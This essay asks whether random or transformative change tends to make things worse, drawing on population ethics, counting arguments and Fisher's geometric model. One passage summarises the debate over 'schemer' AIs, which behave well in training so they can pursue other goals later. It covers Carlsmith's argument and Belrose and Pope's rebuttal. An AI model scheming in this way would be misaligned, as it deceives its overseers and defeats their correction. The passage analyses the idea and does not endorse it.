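# Does most random change make things worse? How to judge transformative change when most possible futures may be bad

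## The question, and what a future is compared with

Transformative change is a change in how society works at least as large as the adoption of farming or industry. Philosophers, economists and people who study the future disagree about whether to expect the next one to make the world better or worse. Some argue that nearly all the ways a world could be arranged are bad, so they expect radical change to go badly unless something steers it. Others argue from history that people have adapted to enormous changes before and that their descendants were mostly better off.

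Only a very large change meets this definition. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Stanford historian Ian Morris imagined telling an ice-age hunter-gatherer that the world economy would one day be thirty times larger. The hunter-gatherer could easily understand the number, but could hardly grasp what had to happen first. In Morris's words, "Everything that you hold dear will be completely destroyed." Mobile bands of a couple of dozen people, with very little hierarchy, would have to settle in permanent villages, where they would face new diseases and, later, chiefs, kings and long days of ploughing.

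A milder form of the same dispute appears in ordinary politics. The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks most change is bad unless something vets it, describes it in *Small Change Good, Big Change Bad?*, using examples such as immigration, nature preserves and the genetic modification of humans. One side considers the small change being proposed and sees little harm in it. The other imagines the trend continuing for generations and is alarmed. Hanson explains that people rarely think the present level of anything is exactly right, but they usually think the best level is close to it. A small step might then help, while a very large one would almost have to overshoot. Applied to a whole society instead of a single quantity, this reasoning becomes a general reason to fear transformative change.

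### The two arguments

In premise form, the pessimistic argument runs:

1. Most possible arrangements of the world are worse than the present one.
2. A radical change moves the world to an arrangement that nobody chose for its goodness.
3. So a radical change probably makes things worse.

The optimistic argument runs:

1. Past transformative changes were large and mostly unplanned.
2. People adapted to them, and later lives were better.
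3. So the next transformative change will probably be good too.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended the "mostly unplanned" part in *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), a recorded call with Carl Shulman, Robert Wiblin and others. He trusted the track record of people who simply tried to be useful more than that of people with a long-range plan.

The two arguments use different kinds of reasoning. The pessimistic argument needs only a view about what is possible and which possibilities change tends to produce, so someone who knew no history could make it. The optimistic argument is an induction from a very short list of historical cases and doesn't depend on any view about the full range of possibilities.

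The pessimistic and optimistic arguments do conflict, though. A forager just before the adoption of farming, or a farmer just before industry, could have used the pessimistic argument and reached the same gloomy conclusion. If later lives really were better, a defender of the argument has to explain why those predictions failed, and there seem to be two possible explanations. One is luck, and the other is that forces such as competition, imitation and people fixing what hurt them kept pushing the results towards the good, so the changes were less random than they looked. A pessimist who accepts the second explanation can no longer claim that nothing steers radical change, at least for the past, and the argument then depends on whether the same forces would act on the next change. The optimist has a similar problem, because if those forces produced the good results, the record supports optimism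 only about changes on which they still act.

Both arguments also lean on "better" and "worse" without saying better or worse than what.

### Three baselines

A baseline is what a future is measured against. Three are in common use, and people often slide between them without noticing.

The present is the obvious thing to compare a future with, but a single year of today's world is a poor match for a civilisation that might last a million years. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-run future, MacAskill (2025) therefore imagines a "present-day" future, in which the main features of today's world continue for as long as the future being compared with it. He counts only human lives in it, a restriction that matters later.

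The zero point is an empty world, where nobody exists for whom things could go well or badly. A future can fall below zero if it holds more misery than anything good could make up for. Writers often use human extinction as the zero point, which is close enough if only humans count, but not if animals count too, because a world without humans would still contain many animals.

The third baseline is the best future that could feasibly be reached. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill place it at the 99.99th percentile of all the ways the future might turn out, ranked from worst to best and weighted by likelihood. A future at least this good has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening, but the baseline is still well short of perfect. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the baseline's value, and mostly-great if it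 has at least 50%.

The essay defines percentages of value, which can sound falsely precise, in terms of the gambles worth taking. Suppose someone must choose between a lesser future for certain and a coin toss between a near-best future and near-term extinction. If the coin toss is the better choice, the near-best future counts as more than twice as good as the lesser one.

Suppose the empty world scores 0, the best feasible future scores 100, and the continuation of today's world scores 10, a number invented for this example. A transformation then leaves people fed and at peace, but sicker than today, working longer hours, and under rulers whom nobody can remove. Their lives are still worth living, and this future scores 6. On the gamble definition, it is exactly as good as a lottery with a 6% chance of the best feasible future and a 94% chance of extinction.

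This future is 4 points worse than the present, 6 better than nothing and 94 short of the best. Commentators who agree on every fact about it could still call it a decline, a lucky escape or an almost total failure, depending on which comparison they make. A future that scored 30 would be three times as good as the present but would still have lost most of what was possible. MacAskill describes this kind of case when he writes that a future could be wonderful compared with the current world and yet fall radically short.

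This kind of mix-up happens even among specialists. In January 2014 Karnofsky met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. According to the summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky took "existential risk" to mean events that would more or less immediately wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser used it for anything that leaves humanity drastically short of its potential, including a future in which people survive but never settle space. Karnofsky was comparing futures with an empty world, while they were comparing them with the best feasible future. The confusion took up much of the first nine pages of the transcript.

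Shortfalls can be small as well as drastic. In *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead gives a toy example in which people manage climate change badly and the future is 1% worse forever. Humanity survives, and people might still live far better than today, so the loss is visible only when that future is compared with what could have been.

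### From possibilities to probabilities

The space of possible futures is all the ways the world could come to be arranged, before anyone assigns probabilities to them. "Most arrangements are worse" is a claim about how many of these futures are worse, and we can't predict from that count alone whether the actual future will be worse.

A forecast requires a weighting, which assigns probabilities to the possible futures. An outcome that occurs in very few possible futures can still be the most likely one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay, illustrates this with powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a heavier-than-air flying machine, yet powered flight is everywhere because designers were trying to achieve it.

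A change is random if its direction is unrelated to whether it makes things better. It need not be equally likely to go every way. If the wind nearly always blows from the west, a drifting boat will mostly go east. Its path is fairly predictable, but the wind's direction has nothing to do with where the harbour lies. If the harbour happens to be in the east, the boat may well reach it, but only by luck. The pessimistic argument depends on radical change being random in this sense, or nearly so. Unpredictability would not be enough, because a change can surprise everyone and still tend towards the good.

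Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It matters here because both arguments conclude with "probably", and "probably worse" is a different claim from "worse on average".

Suppose, on the same scale, that the present scores 10 and a change could lead to ten equally likely futures, of which nine score 5 and one scores 80. The change makes things worse nine times out of ten, but its expected value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 80 = 12.5, which is higher than the present's score. Suppose instead that nine of the futures score 11 and the last is the empty world, which scores 0. This change makes things better nine times out of ten, but its expected value is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.9, slightly below the present's score. So someone could accept that a change would probably make things worse and still want it, or accept that it would probably make things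 better and still refuse it.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of nine futures valued at 5 and one at 80, people work towards the good future until its probability is one half. The chance of ending up worse off falls from 90% to 50%, and the expected value rises from 12.5 to 42.5. Steering produces both changes by altering the probabilities of the same ten futures.

The choice of baseline also affects these calculations. MacAskill supposes, for illustration, an 80% chance that humanity avoids a roughly worthless future this century, and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if it does. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of that future by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as the best feasible one would add 90% of that value with an 80% chance, a gain of 72%, which is 36 times as much. But that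 ratio depends on comparing outcomes with the best feasible future. Given the same numbers, someone who wants only that the future be no worse than today, and who puts today at 10 as above, would find the surviving futures good enough already and see the 20% chance of catastrophe as the whole problem.

### Good for whom

Every score so far depends on a standpoint, meaning a view about whose lives count and what makes them go well. There are three main views on whose lives count.

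The narrowest view counts only present people, those alive when the change arrives. Morris's forager is one of them, and to the forager, losing a whole way of life matters a great deal whatever comes after.

A wider standpoint also counts future people. They may vastly outnumber the living, and many of them will exist only if the change happens, which raises the question of how much it is worth to bring someone into existence. The participants in the MIRI conversation discussed whether causing extra future lives should count for at least a tenth as much, per life, as saving people today. Karnofsky was very unsure, more so than Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Beckstead doubts that the answer matters so much. If a large future population will exist anyway, making its lives 1% worse is a great loss even to someone who sees little value in creating extra people.

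The widest standpoint includes every being that can feel. It counts animals, which MacAskill's "present-day" comparison leaves out, so a change that helps people could still count as a disaster because of its effect on animals. Forethought adds digital beings, which might one day greatly outnumber biological ones. If their owners treated them like any other software, a future that delighted every human could still lose most of its possible value.

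Comparing futures also requires a rule for adding up the lives that count. One future might have 10 billion people at a wellbeing of 8 each, and another 100 billion people at a wellbeing of 1. The total view in population ethics sums everyone's wellbeing, so the larger population is better, with 100 billion against 80 billion. A critical-level view counts only the wellbeing above some threshold and subtracts any shortfall below it. With the threshold at 2, the smaller population scores 60 billion and the larger one scores −100 billion, which makes the larger one worse than an empty world, which scores 0.

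A judgement also depends on what a good life consists of: pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Forethought points out that these accounts have mostly the same practical implications today, since money, health and education serve all of them fairly well. Their implications would diverge in a society able to design new kinds of minds. Beings in permanent bliss, with no friends and no knowledge, would have excellent lives on the pleasure account and close to worthless ones on the list account. The larger the change, the more a judgement of it depends on the standpoint it is made from, so the standpoint can safely be left vague when judging a new bus route but not when judging a transformation.

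None of this requires objective moral facts. MacAskill suggests that a reader who doubts them can replace "the correct moral view" with "the preferences I'd have after ideal reflection", and most of the reasoning still applies.

### The order of the judgement

Someone who has to judge a forecast or proposal of transformative change can take the steps in this order:

1. Fix the comparison: name the baseline and the standpoint.
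2. Ask what share of the possible futures would be worse, and then what weighting turns that share into a probability.
3. Allow for step size, which is how far the change moves the world from its present state, and for aim, which is how closely its direction matches the direction of improvement.
4. If the baseline is the best feasible future, ask how narrow the set of very good futures is.
5. Allow for adaptation, both by people who get used to new conditions and by societies that correct what goes wrong.
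6. Read the historical record of past transformations, for animals as well as people.
7. Test whether that record applies to a society very different from any in it.
8. Check the judge for bias, towards change as well as against it.
9. Decide, using the value of the outcomes as well as their odds.

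## Why most arrangements of matter would be worse, and what the count leaves out

The pessimistic argument starts from the claim that most possible arrangements of the world are worse than the present one. Its best-known support comes from biology. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins imagines jumbling the parts of an airliner at random. The parts could be put together in billions of ways, but only one or a very few of the results would fly.

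Every scrap heap is improbable too, since throwing the parts down again would produce a different heap. An arrangement that can fly is different because people can specify the ability to fly before they see how the parts land. Dawkins illustrates this with his bicycle lock, which has 4,096 positions. Each position has a 1 in 4,096 chance of coming up, but only 1207 opens the lock, and the manufacturer chose that number before anyone spun the wheels.

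Anyone who counts good societies also needs to set the standard before the change happens. People who grow up in the resulting world will take many of their values from it and will probably approve of it, so if they set the standard, nearly any world could pass. Forethought raises a version of this problem about moral progress: modern people got their values from the history they are judging, so it's no surprise that they see it as having moved in the right direction.

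Dawkins then considers a philosopher who refuses to say in advance what a random lump of cells should be good at, since it might turn out to excel at burrowing or clutching oily rags. Dawkins replies that it must at least keep itself alive long enough to reproduce. There are many ways of doing that, but "vastly more ways of being dead, or rather not alive", and someone could throw cells together for a billion years without producing a lump that can keep itself alive. Staying alive also takes constant work, because a living body keeps its temperature and water content different from those of its surroundings, and these differences fade once the work stops.

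Physics has a more general version of the count. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are consistent with a system's overall state. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2016), gives the example of a sand castle. Wind, waves, seagulls and small children move the grains, and nearly all the arrangements they could produce look nothing like a castle, so it is gone by the next day even if nobody meant to destroy it.

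Pinker thinks the same is true of human affairs. Houses burn down and ships sink because things can go wrong in many more ways than they can go right. People are poor by default, so wealth is what needs explaining. In Big Think's *Against chaos*, he explains that this is why *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 defence of progress, starts from the second law.

Accepting the count doesn't require pessimism, since Pinker accepts it and is an optimist about the modern world. He told Andy Fitch in an interview, *How We Evaluate Our Current Circumstances*, that people who expect squalor, disease and early death by default will see democracy and the rule of law as victories, while people who expect harmony and plenty will look for a culprit whenever something goes wrong. But he is cautious about change, and writes in his essay that it is better to work on problems one by one than "to start a conflagration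 and hope for the best".

Good arrangements are rare mainly because many things have to go right at once. Suppose a tolerable society needs ten things, such as food, clean water and peace, and a random reshuffle leaves each of them working half the time. If the ten are independent, all of them survive in one of every 2¹⁰ = 1,024 reshuffles on average. But they are linked, since a town at peace is more likely to bring in its harvest. If the links were so tight that all ten always survived or failed together, the chance would be one half. A count that ignores how the parts of a society depend on each other can therefore understate the chance of a tolerable society by a factor of about 500.

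A bigger limitation of the physical version is that most arrangements of matter are dust and gas, with no society at all. They sit at the zero point, far below the present but no worse than an empty world. There can be no misery without brains, and atoms thrown together at random would be no more likely to form a torture chamber than a hospital.

Disorder isn't the same as badness, either, and a well-run prison camp is very orderly despite being bad. The anthropologist John Tooby points out in *Falling Into Place* (2012) that what counts as order depends on a frame of reference. The body depends on oxygen spreading from the lungs into the blood, even though this mixes the molecules and so increases physical disorder. We can't tell from the second law alone which changes to a society would be bad. To judge that, we would need to count possible societies rather than arrangements of matter.

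### A constitution drawn at random

In a thought experiment from an online forum, an AI with magical powers decides to give humanity a "Constitution of Earth" and thinks the fairest method is to choose one at random. It generates every possible sequence of 10,000 English words. (With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of sequences has about 43,000 digits.) It discards the overwhelming majority, which make no sense, and then everything that nobody could read as a constitution. It picks one of the remaining texts, each with equal probability. Smaller AIs will enforce the text perfectly while the first AI leaves to explore other galaxies. How optimistic should a citizen of Earth feel just before the text is announced?

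A constitution chosen at random from the meaningful ones would probably not be very good. It could give all the land to people born on a Tuesday, or order a war every spring. This thought experiment is harder to dismiss than the sand castle because the AI has already removed the gibberish. Every remaining text describes a society with people in it, so the pessimism no longer depends on counting arrangements of matter that are only dust.

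Some of the pessimism, though, comes from the conditions that nobody can amend the text and enforcement never fails, rather than from the draw itself. Real countries have adopted bad constitutions and later amended, ignored or replaced them. If the citizens of Earth could do the same, a bad draw might give them some unpleasant years instead of ruining their whole future.

A commenter on the thought experiment objected to the word "randomly", since a random draw need not give every text the same chance. The commenter thought that treating "random" as "equally likely" distracts people from their real disagreement, which is over how the constitution gets chosen. Delegates to a constitutional convention copy from older constitutions, bargain with each other and expect to live under the result, even though nobody can fully predict the text they will produce. The thought experiment's author, who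 had the design of AI systems in mind, called the objection fair but still doubted that training an AI on human texts and feedback would give it values like people's.

Even if every 10,000-word text is equally likely, some political systems are much more likely than others. Suppose the four words "everyone obeys the king" fully describe one system. The other 9,996 words can be almost anything that doesn't contradict them, so a huge number of texts would set up that monarchy. A careful balance of courts, parliaments and provinces might take all 10,000 words to describe, so far fewer texts would set it up. The monarchy would therefore be far more likely than the balanced system if we drew from all texts with equal chances, but no more likely if we drew from all systems that way.

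### When a count gives a probability

Counting possibilities gives a probability directly only if they are all equally likely. Four of a die's six faces show a number above two, so a fair die has a 4/6 chance of landing on one of them. A loaded die has the same faces, but some are more likely to come up than others, so counting them doesn't give the probability.

Under the principle of indifference, people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them. A pessimist could use this rule to go from "most futures are worse" to "the future will probably be worse". But the probabilities it gives depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose three people have the same information about a future society, and none of them knows how it will choose its rulers. The first divides the possibilities into "election" and "anything else", and gives elections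 a probability of 1/2. The second lists election, inheritance, military force and religious appointment, and gives elections 1/4. The third uses the same list but splits elections into direct and indirect ones, which makes five possibilities and gives elections 2/5.

Dividing the possibilities as finely as possible doesn't help, because many quantities vary continuously and have no finest division. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle, is drawn at random. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side.

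- Suppose both endpoints are random. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side only if the other endpoint falls on the arc between the remaining corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- Suppose instead that someone picks a random radius and a random point along it, and draws the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
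- Or suppose someone picks a random point inside the circle and makes it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius. The smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each of the three answers comes from treating a different thing as equally likely to fall anywhere, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. A "random future" is even less well defined, because there isn't even an agreed list of ways to draw one.

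Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that coins and dice land evenly because people make them to, so they don't support the principle of indifference. They also discuss, but don't accept, a repair by the philosopher Michael Huemer. When one thing explains another, Huemer would spread probability evenly over the possibilities for the first and use those to work out the probabilities for the second. For societies, that would mean starting from causes, such as what people want and how much power they have. This seems like good advice, but once a forecaster has worked out what the causes are and how they operate, the forecast will rest mostly on that work and very little on indifference.

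It's hard to give up the principle altogether. If one of a town's thousand residents committed a murder and there is no other evidence, a detective who gives a particular resident a 50% chance of being guilty has made a mistake. Residents are a natural unit to count because exactly one of them is the murderer, but there is no equally natural way to divide possible futures into units.

There is a similar dispute about the goals of AI systems. Belrose and Pope were answering an argument in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* about schemers, which are AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue some other goal later. According to the argument, a very wide range of goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, so, other things equal, training should produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning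 would show that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 problems in four-digit addition. Of all the functions that fit those problems perfectly, the share that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to compute, yet networks do generalise. Commenters answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted the network's internal settings, which are what training adjusts, instead of functions. More settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so counting settings gives simple functions more weight and does predict that networks generalise. One defender added that under every reasonable weighting, most goals would still differ from what people want. A sceptic asked what the counting adds if the result depends so heavily on the weights. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, which leans towards the sceptics, grants that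 counts provide some evidence, but less of it the further they are from how developers actually train these systems. That seems about right. The addition example is a good reason not to weight all functions equally, but it doesn't justify Belrose and Pope's own estimate that spontaneous scheming has a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less, because refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely.

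### Selection and design

A forecaster needs to consider the process that produces the outcomes rather than weight them all equally. In the earlier example of powered flight, that process was design. But as Forethought notes, flight also evolved in animals more than once without anybody aiming at it, even though only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings.

Dawkins's bicycle lock helps to explain how a search can find a rare combination among many wrong ones. A lock with four dials and eight settings on each has 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 combinations. A thief who learns only whether the whole combination is right may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs to try at most 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 32 settings. There are as many wrong combinations as before, but the thief can recognise a partial success and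 keep it.

Natural selection works in a similar way. Copying errors are random, but organisms with harmful errors reproduce less. Those errors die out, while helpful ones spread. Tooby describes disease, injury and ageing as random movements away from the "narrowly organized set of states that we value". He calls natural selection the only known natural counterweight to this tendency.

Creationists have often used the count against evolution by calculating the odds that a whole protein would appear in one go. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this to arguing that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. The proteins that people use to see red and green are about 96% similar. The green one would be extremely unlikely to arise from scratch, but it could fairly easily arise from the red one. Most things that work resemble other things that work, so the number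 of useless alternatives hardly matters if small working steps lead from one to the next. A radical change to a society may skip those steps, so the size of a change needs separate treatment.

Selection favours whatever gets copied, which need not be good for anyone. As Pinker reminded Fitch, evolution selected for reproductive success rather than well-being. A painful fear of predators can help an animal leave more offspring. Similarly, a firm that saves money by dumping its waste in a river may undercut its cleaner rivals and drive them out of business. The result isn't random, since competition reliably produces cheap goods, but it's bad for the river and everyone who drinks from it. Showing that a change isn't random therefore removes one reason to expect the worst, but it gives no reason to expect improvement until we know what the process favours.

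### The asymmetry of intentions

People, unlike natural selection, can aim at good outcomes directly. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill finds hope in the fact that many people pursue good things for their own sake, such as a good life for themselves, their families and their communities, while hardly anyone pursues bad things that way. Violent psychopaths are rare, and a lot of harm, such as pollution, is a side effect of pursuing something else. So if technology gives people more power over the world, they will probably use it mostly to make things better. Someone might one day try to build the best possible world, but almost nobody would try to build the worst. MacAskill concludes that the best futures are more likely than the worst ones, even though he thinks the worst would be more bad than the best would be good.

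In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that he raised the figure to nearly 10% after seeing arguments that people might converge on good aims or compromise over them, and then settled on 5–10%. He still expects people to miss most of what they could achieve.

The obvious objection is that terrible things can happen without anyone wanting them. Factory farming, which now kills tens of billions of land animals a year, is the standard example. Farmers want to make a living and shoppers want cheap meat, and hens suffer as a result, even though very few of these people want them to.

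A defender of the asymmetry can reply that side effects are easier to get rid of than goals. If meat grown without animals became cheaper and tasted as good, most farmers and shoppers would have little reason to keep hens in cages, whereas a sadist would want to carry on. That difference is real, but new technology can also create side effects, as industrial farming did. And "side effect" may be too kind a term for factory farming, since people know about the suffering, could end it, and mostly choose not to.

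Whether people correct a harmful side effect depends a lot on who suffers from it. Those who can vote, strike, leave or offer something in trade can usually get others to pay attention, and most groups gain more from cooperating than from fighting. Forethought attributes much of the progress against discrimination to groups that campaigned for themselves, and points out that chickens can't do this. Digital minds designed to be unable to complain couldn't do it either. The asymmetry of intentions is therefore much more reassuring about harm to people with some power than about harm to anyone else.

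People also do some harm deliberately without valuing it for its own sake, such as when they take revenge or threaten each other. A threat has to be believable, so someone who makes threats may sometimes have to carry one out. Successful threats aren't carried out, and a firm policy of never giving in might discourage people from making them. It's very hard to say how much harm threats would add to the future.

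How good people's intentions need to be depends on the standard we judge the future by. Forethought describes Alice, who wants to help the poor or support a friend, and who would carry on even if she learned that something else would do more good. Plenty of people have good aims like these, and that may well be enough to make the future better than the present. To get anywhere near the best feasible future, people would probably also have to notice when their favourite aims were mistaken and change them, which far fewer people seem willing to do.

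MacAskill's argument also relies on human psychology staying roughly as it is. If people learn to alter their own minds, each generation will choose its alterations with minds shaped by the previous generation's choices. People who had made themselves less anxious might also have become more impulsive, and might then choose changes their cautious grandparents would have refused. After enough generations, nobody could be confident that their descendants would still want good things for each other.

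### What needs an explanation

If nothing steers a radical change, the count is a good reason to expect damage. The figures vary widely depending on how the possibilities are divided up, but it's hard to find a natural division in which working societies are common. So anyone who forecasts a good outcome needs a reason other than luck to expect it.

Specific bad outcomes also need explaining, and the only outcome that needs no special explanation is that things stop working. A stable world dictatorship, for example, is a rare and complicated arrangement, so anyone who predicts one should be able to say who would build it and what would keep it going.

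Suppose a government proposes to replace every school with a new kind. If it has already tried the new schools in twenty towns and closed the ones where children learned less, it hardly matters how many terrible school systems are possible. If the only reason for confidence is that everyone involved means well, that is some evidence in the plan's favor, but critics should ask which children the new schools would suit badly and whether their parents could get anything changed.

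## How the size and aim of a change affect its chance of improving things

Biology has an exact version of Hanson's point that a very large step would almost have to overshoot. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher asked how likely a random mutation is to make an organism better adapted to its surroundings. He compared the organism to a microscope that is already in focus, or nearly in focus. Moving each lens very slightly in a random direction has almost an even chance of sharpening the image, while knocking the lenses well out of place will almost certainly blur it.

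Fisher turned this comparison into geometry that works the same way for a society as for an organism. Suppose that n features of a society matter, such as how long people live and how often they go hungry. If each feature is an axis, the present state of the society is a point in n-dimensional space. The optimum is the point where every feature has its best value, and d is the straight-line distance from the present state to the optimum. The model assumes that how good the society is depends only on d, and that a smaller d is better.

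A change moves the society a distance r, the step size. The angle θ between the direction of the change and the direction of the optimum measures aim. At 0° the change heads straight for the optimum, at 90° it goes sideways, and at 180° it goes directly away.

### From distance to probability

Part of the step, with length r cos θ, runs along the line to the optimum. The rest, with length r sin θ, runs at right angles to that line. After the change, the society still has d − r cos θ to go along the line and is r sin θ off to one side, so by Pythagoras's theorem:

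new distance² = (d − r cos θ)² + (r sin θ)² = d² + r² − 2dr cos θ

The change helps if this is less than d², which means that r² must be less than 2dr cos θ. Dividing both sides by 2dr gives the condition:

cos θ > r/(2d)

A step of length r, taken at an angle θ from the direction of an optimum at distance d, ends closer to the optimum only if 2dr cos θ is greater than r². Doubling the step doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so a larger step needs a better aim. Once r reaches 2d, no step can end closer, because cos θ can't exceed 1. Even a perfectly aimed step of that length passes the optimum and ends at least as far away on the other side.

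If the direction is random, cos θ is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero. Its typical size is 1/√n, because the squared cosines of the angles between a direction and n perpendicular axes always add up to 1, so each averages 1/n. When n is large, cos θ roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n. To help, it has to be at least r√n/(2d) standard deviations above its average, so:

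chance of improvement ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n/(2d))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) explains that a random step has an appreciable chance of helping only if it is smaller than about d/√n, where d is the distance to the optimum and n is the number of features. With 100 features, that limit is a tenth of the distance to the optimum.

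| Step size (n = 100, d = 1) | Chance that a random direction helps | Aim needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 31% | within 87° |
| 0.5 | about 0.6% | within 76° |
| 1 | under one in a million | within 60° |
| 2 or more | none | no aim is enough |

The bell curve is a loose approximation in the third row. It gives a chance of about one in 3.5 million, but the exact figure is nearer one in 20 million.

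Getting within 60° of the right direction is very demanding when there are 100 features. Suppose each feature is 0.1 away from its best value, which makes d = √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. A change of size 1 could move every feature by 0.1, either towards its best value or away from it. A feature that moves the right way reaches its best value, while one that moves the wrong way ends up 0.2 away and adds four times as much to the squared distance as before. The change helps only if more than 75 of the 100 features move the right way, and tossing a coin for each would get about 50 right. A change of size 0.5 needs at least 63 right, and a change of size 0.1 needs at least 53.

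The chance that a random change helps also depends on the number of features. A step of 0.1 helps about 6% of the time with 1,000 features, compared with 31% with 100. In practice, a change that affects more features will often be a larger step too. Hwang and colleagues compare two assumptions about mutations that affect many traits. Under the first, the total size of the change stays the same as the number of traits grows, so each trait moves less. Under the second, which has more empirical support, each trait moves as far as before, so the total size grows with the square root of the number of traits. By the second assumption, a reform that moves 100 features by 0.01 each has a total size of 0.1 and a 31% chance of helping, while one that moves 400 features by 0.01 each has a total size of 0.2 and about a 2% chance.

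The formula applies even when the change is predictable, like the drifting boat's course in a steady wind, as long as improvement is equally likely to lie in any direction relative to the change.

### A worse starting point

A random change is more likely to help people who are in a bad situation, because more of the possible changes would be improvements. With 100 features, a random step of size 0.5 has a 0.6% chance of helping when the distance from the optimum (d) is 1, about 11% when d is 2, and 31% when d is 5. So the pessimistic argument is weaker for a society in a famine or a civil war than for one that is doing well.

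But the chance never exceeds one half, however bad the start. And because cos θ averages zero, a random step adds r² to the squared distance on average, whatever the starting distance d. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses a version of the model in which performance is minus half the squared distance, so a random step of size m lowers performance by m²/2 on average, however well or badly adapted the organism is.

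This average depends on how value falls with distance. If things can hardly get worse, a failed gamble loses little, so a random step can be worth taking on average even though it usually fails. A starving village might reasonably plant an untried crop for this reason. The same reasoning is riskier for a whole world, because a future with enough misery can be worse than an empty one.

### Trying many directions

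Trying many random directions and keeping the best one greatly improves these odds. With 100 features, the best of 1,000 random directions will typically have cos θ near 0.32, an angle of about 71°. Steps of up to about 0.65d in that direction improve things, while a single random step of length 0.65d would have almost no chance of doing so.

The gain is still modest. For a given angle, the best step size is d cos θ, half of the largest step that helps. That step leaves the society at a distance of d sin θ, here about 0.95d, so 1,000 trials close about 5% of the gap. With a million trials, the best direction would typically have cos θ near 0.46, and the best step would close about 11%.

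Repeating the search works much better than searching harder once. If people take the best of 1,000 random directions, move, and then try another 1,000 from the new position, they halve the distance to the optimum in about 13 rounds, or 13,000 trials. To halve it in one leap, they would need a direction within 30° of the optimum, which would take more than 10³⁰ random tries on average to find. Repetition helps because each round builds on the progress of earlier ones, just as a thief can open Dawkins's bicycle lock in far fewer tries if he can keep each partial success.

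Steps can be too small, because the smallest ones achieve little even when they succeed. If people can undo every failure without loss, the expected gain per random trial is largest at a step of about 0.12d, where roughly 27% of trials succeed. Hwang and colleagues describe a related correction to Fisher's conclusion that complex adaptations must come from small mutations. Later biologists realised that chance often eliminates a mutation with a small benefit before it can spread, so mutations of intermediate size contribute the most. Small social improvements can disappear in a similar way, for example when a school drops a slightly better reading method because the teacher who used it retires.

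All of this assumes that people can run the trials separately, tell which one went best, and discard the others. They can do that with a reading method or a crop, but not with a change that reaches the whole world at once, because that is a single trial and everyone has to live with the result.

### What real mutations do

Biologists have tested these ideas by making mutations and measuring how well the mutants grow or reproduce. In vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, about 4% of random mutations were beneficial and nearly 40% were lethal. In one experiment on yeast, 6% of mutations were beneficial, while an early experiment on the gut bacterium *E. coli* found no beneficial mutations.

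Much more detailed figures come from a laboratory experiment in which twelve populations of *E. coli* have been evolving in the same low-sugar medium for more than 75,000 generations. For *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (2024), Couce, Limdi and colleagues inserted pieces of DNA throughout the genomes of the original strain and its descendants. An insertion usually disables the gene it lands in. In the original strain, 6.8% of the insertions were beneficial, 20.5% were harmful, and about 73% had little or no measurable effect.

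In one of the populations, the beneficial share fell to 4.3% after 2,000 generations and to 3.2% after 15,000, by which time the bacteria had become about 50% fitter. In a second experiment, which counted only benefits above 3%, the share was 0.9% in the original strains and 0.5% after 50,000 generations. Fisher's model predicts this decline as d shrinks. The harmful share fits the simple model less well. It should have risen as the bacteria approached the optimum, but it stayed near 20%, and most of the formerly beneficial mutations became neutral rather than harmful.

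Which mutations helped also changed quickly. Only 5.9% of those that were beneficial in the original strain were still beneficial after 2,000 generations, while 77% had become neutral and 17% harmful. Couce and colleagues suggest that many of the beneficial mutations disrupted the same process in the cell, so once one had done so, the others were redundant. Similarly, a country that has just abolished a wasteful tax can't gain by abolishing it again, so a list of reforms that would have helped in the past may be a poor guide to what would help now.

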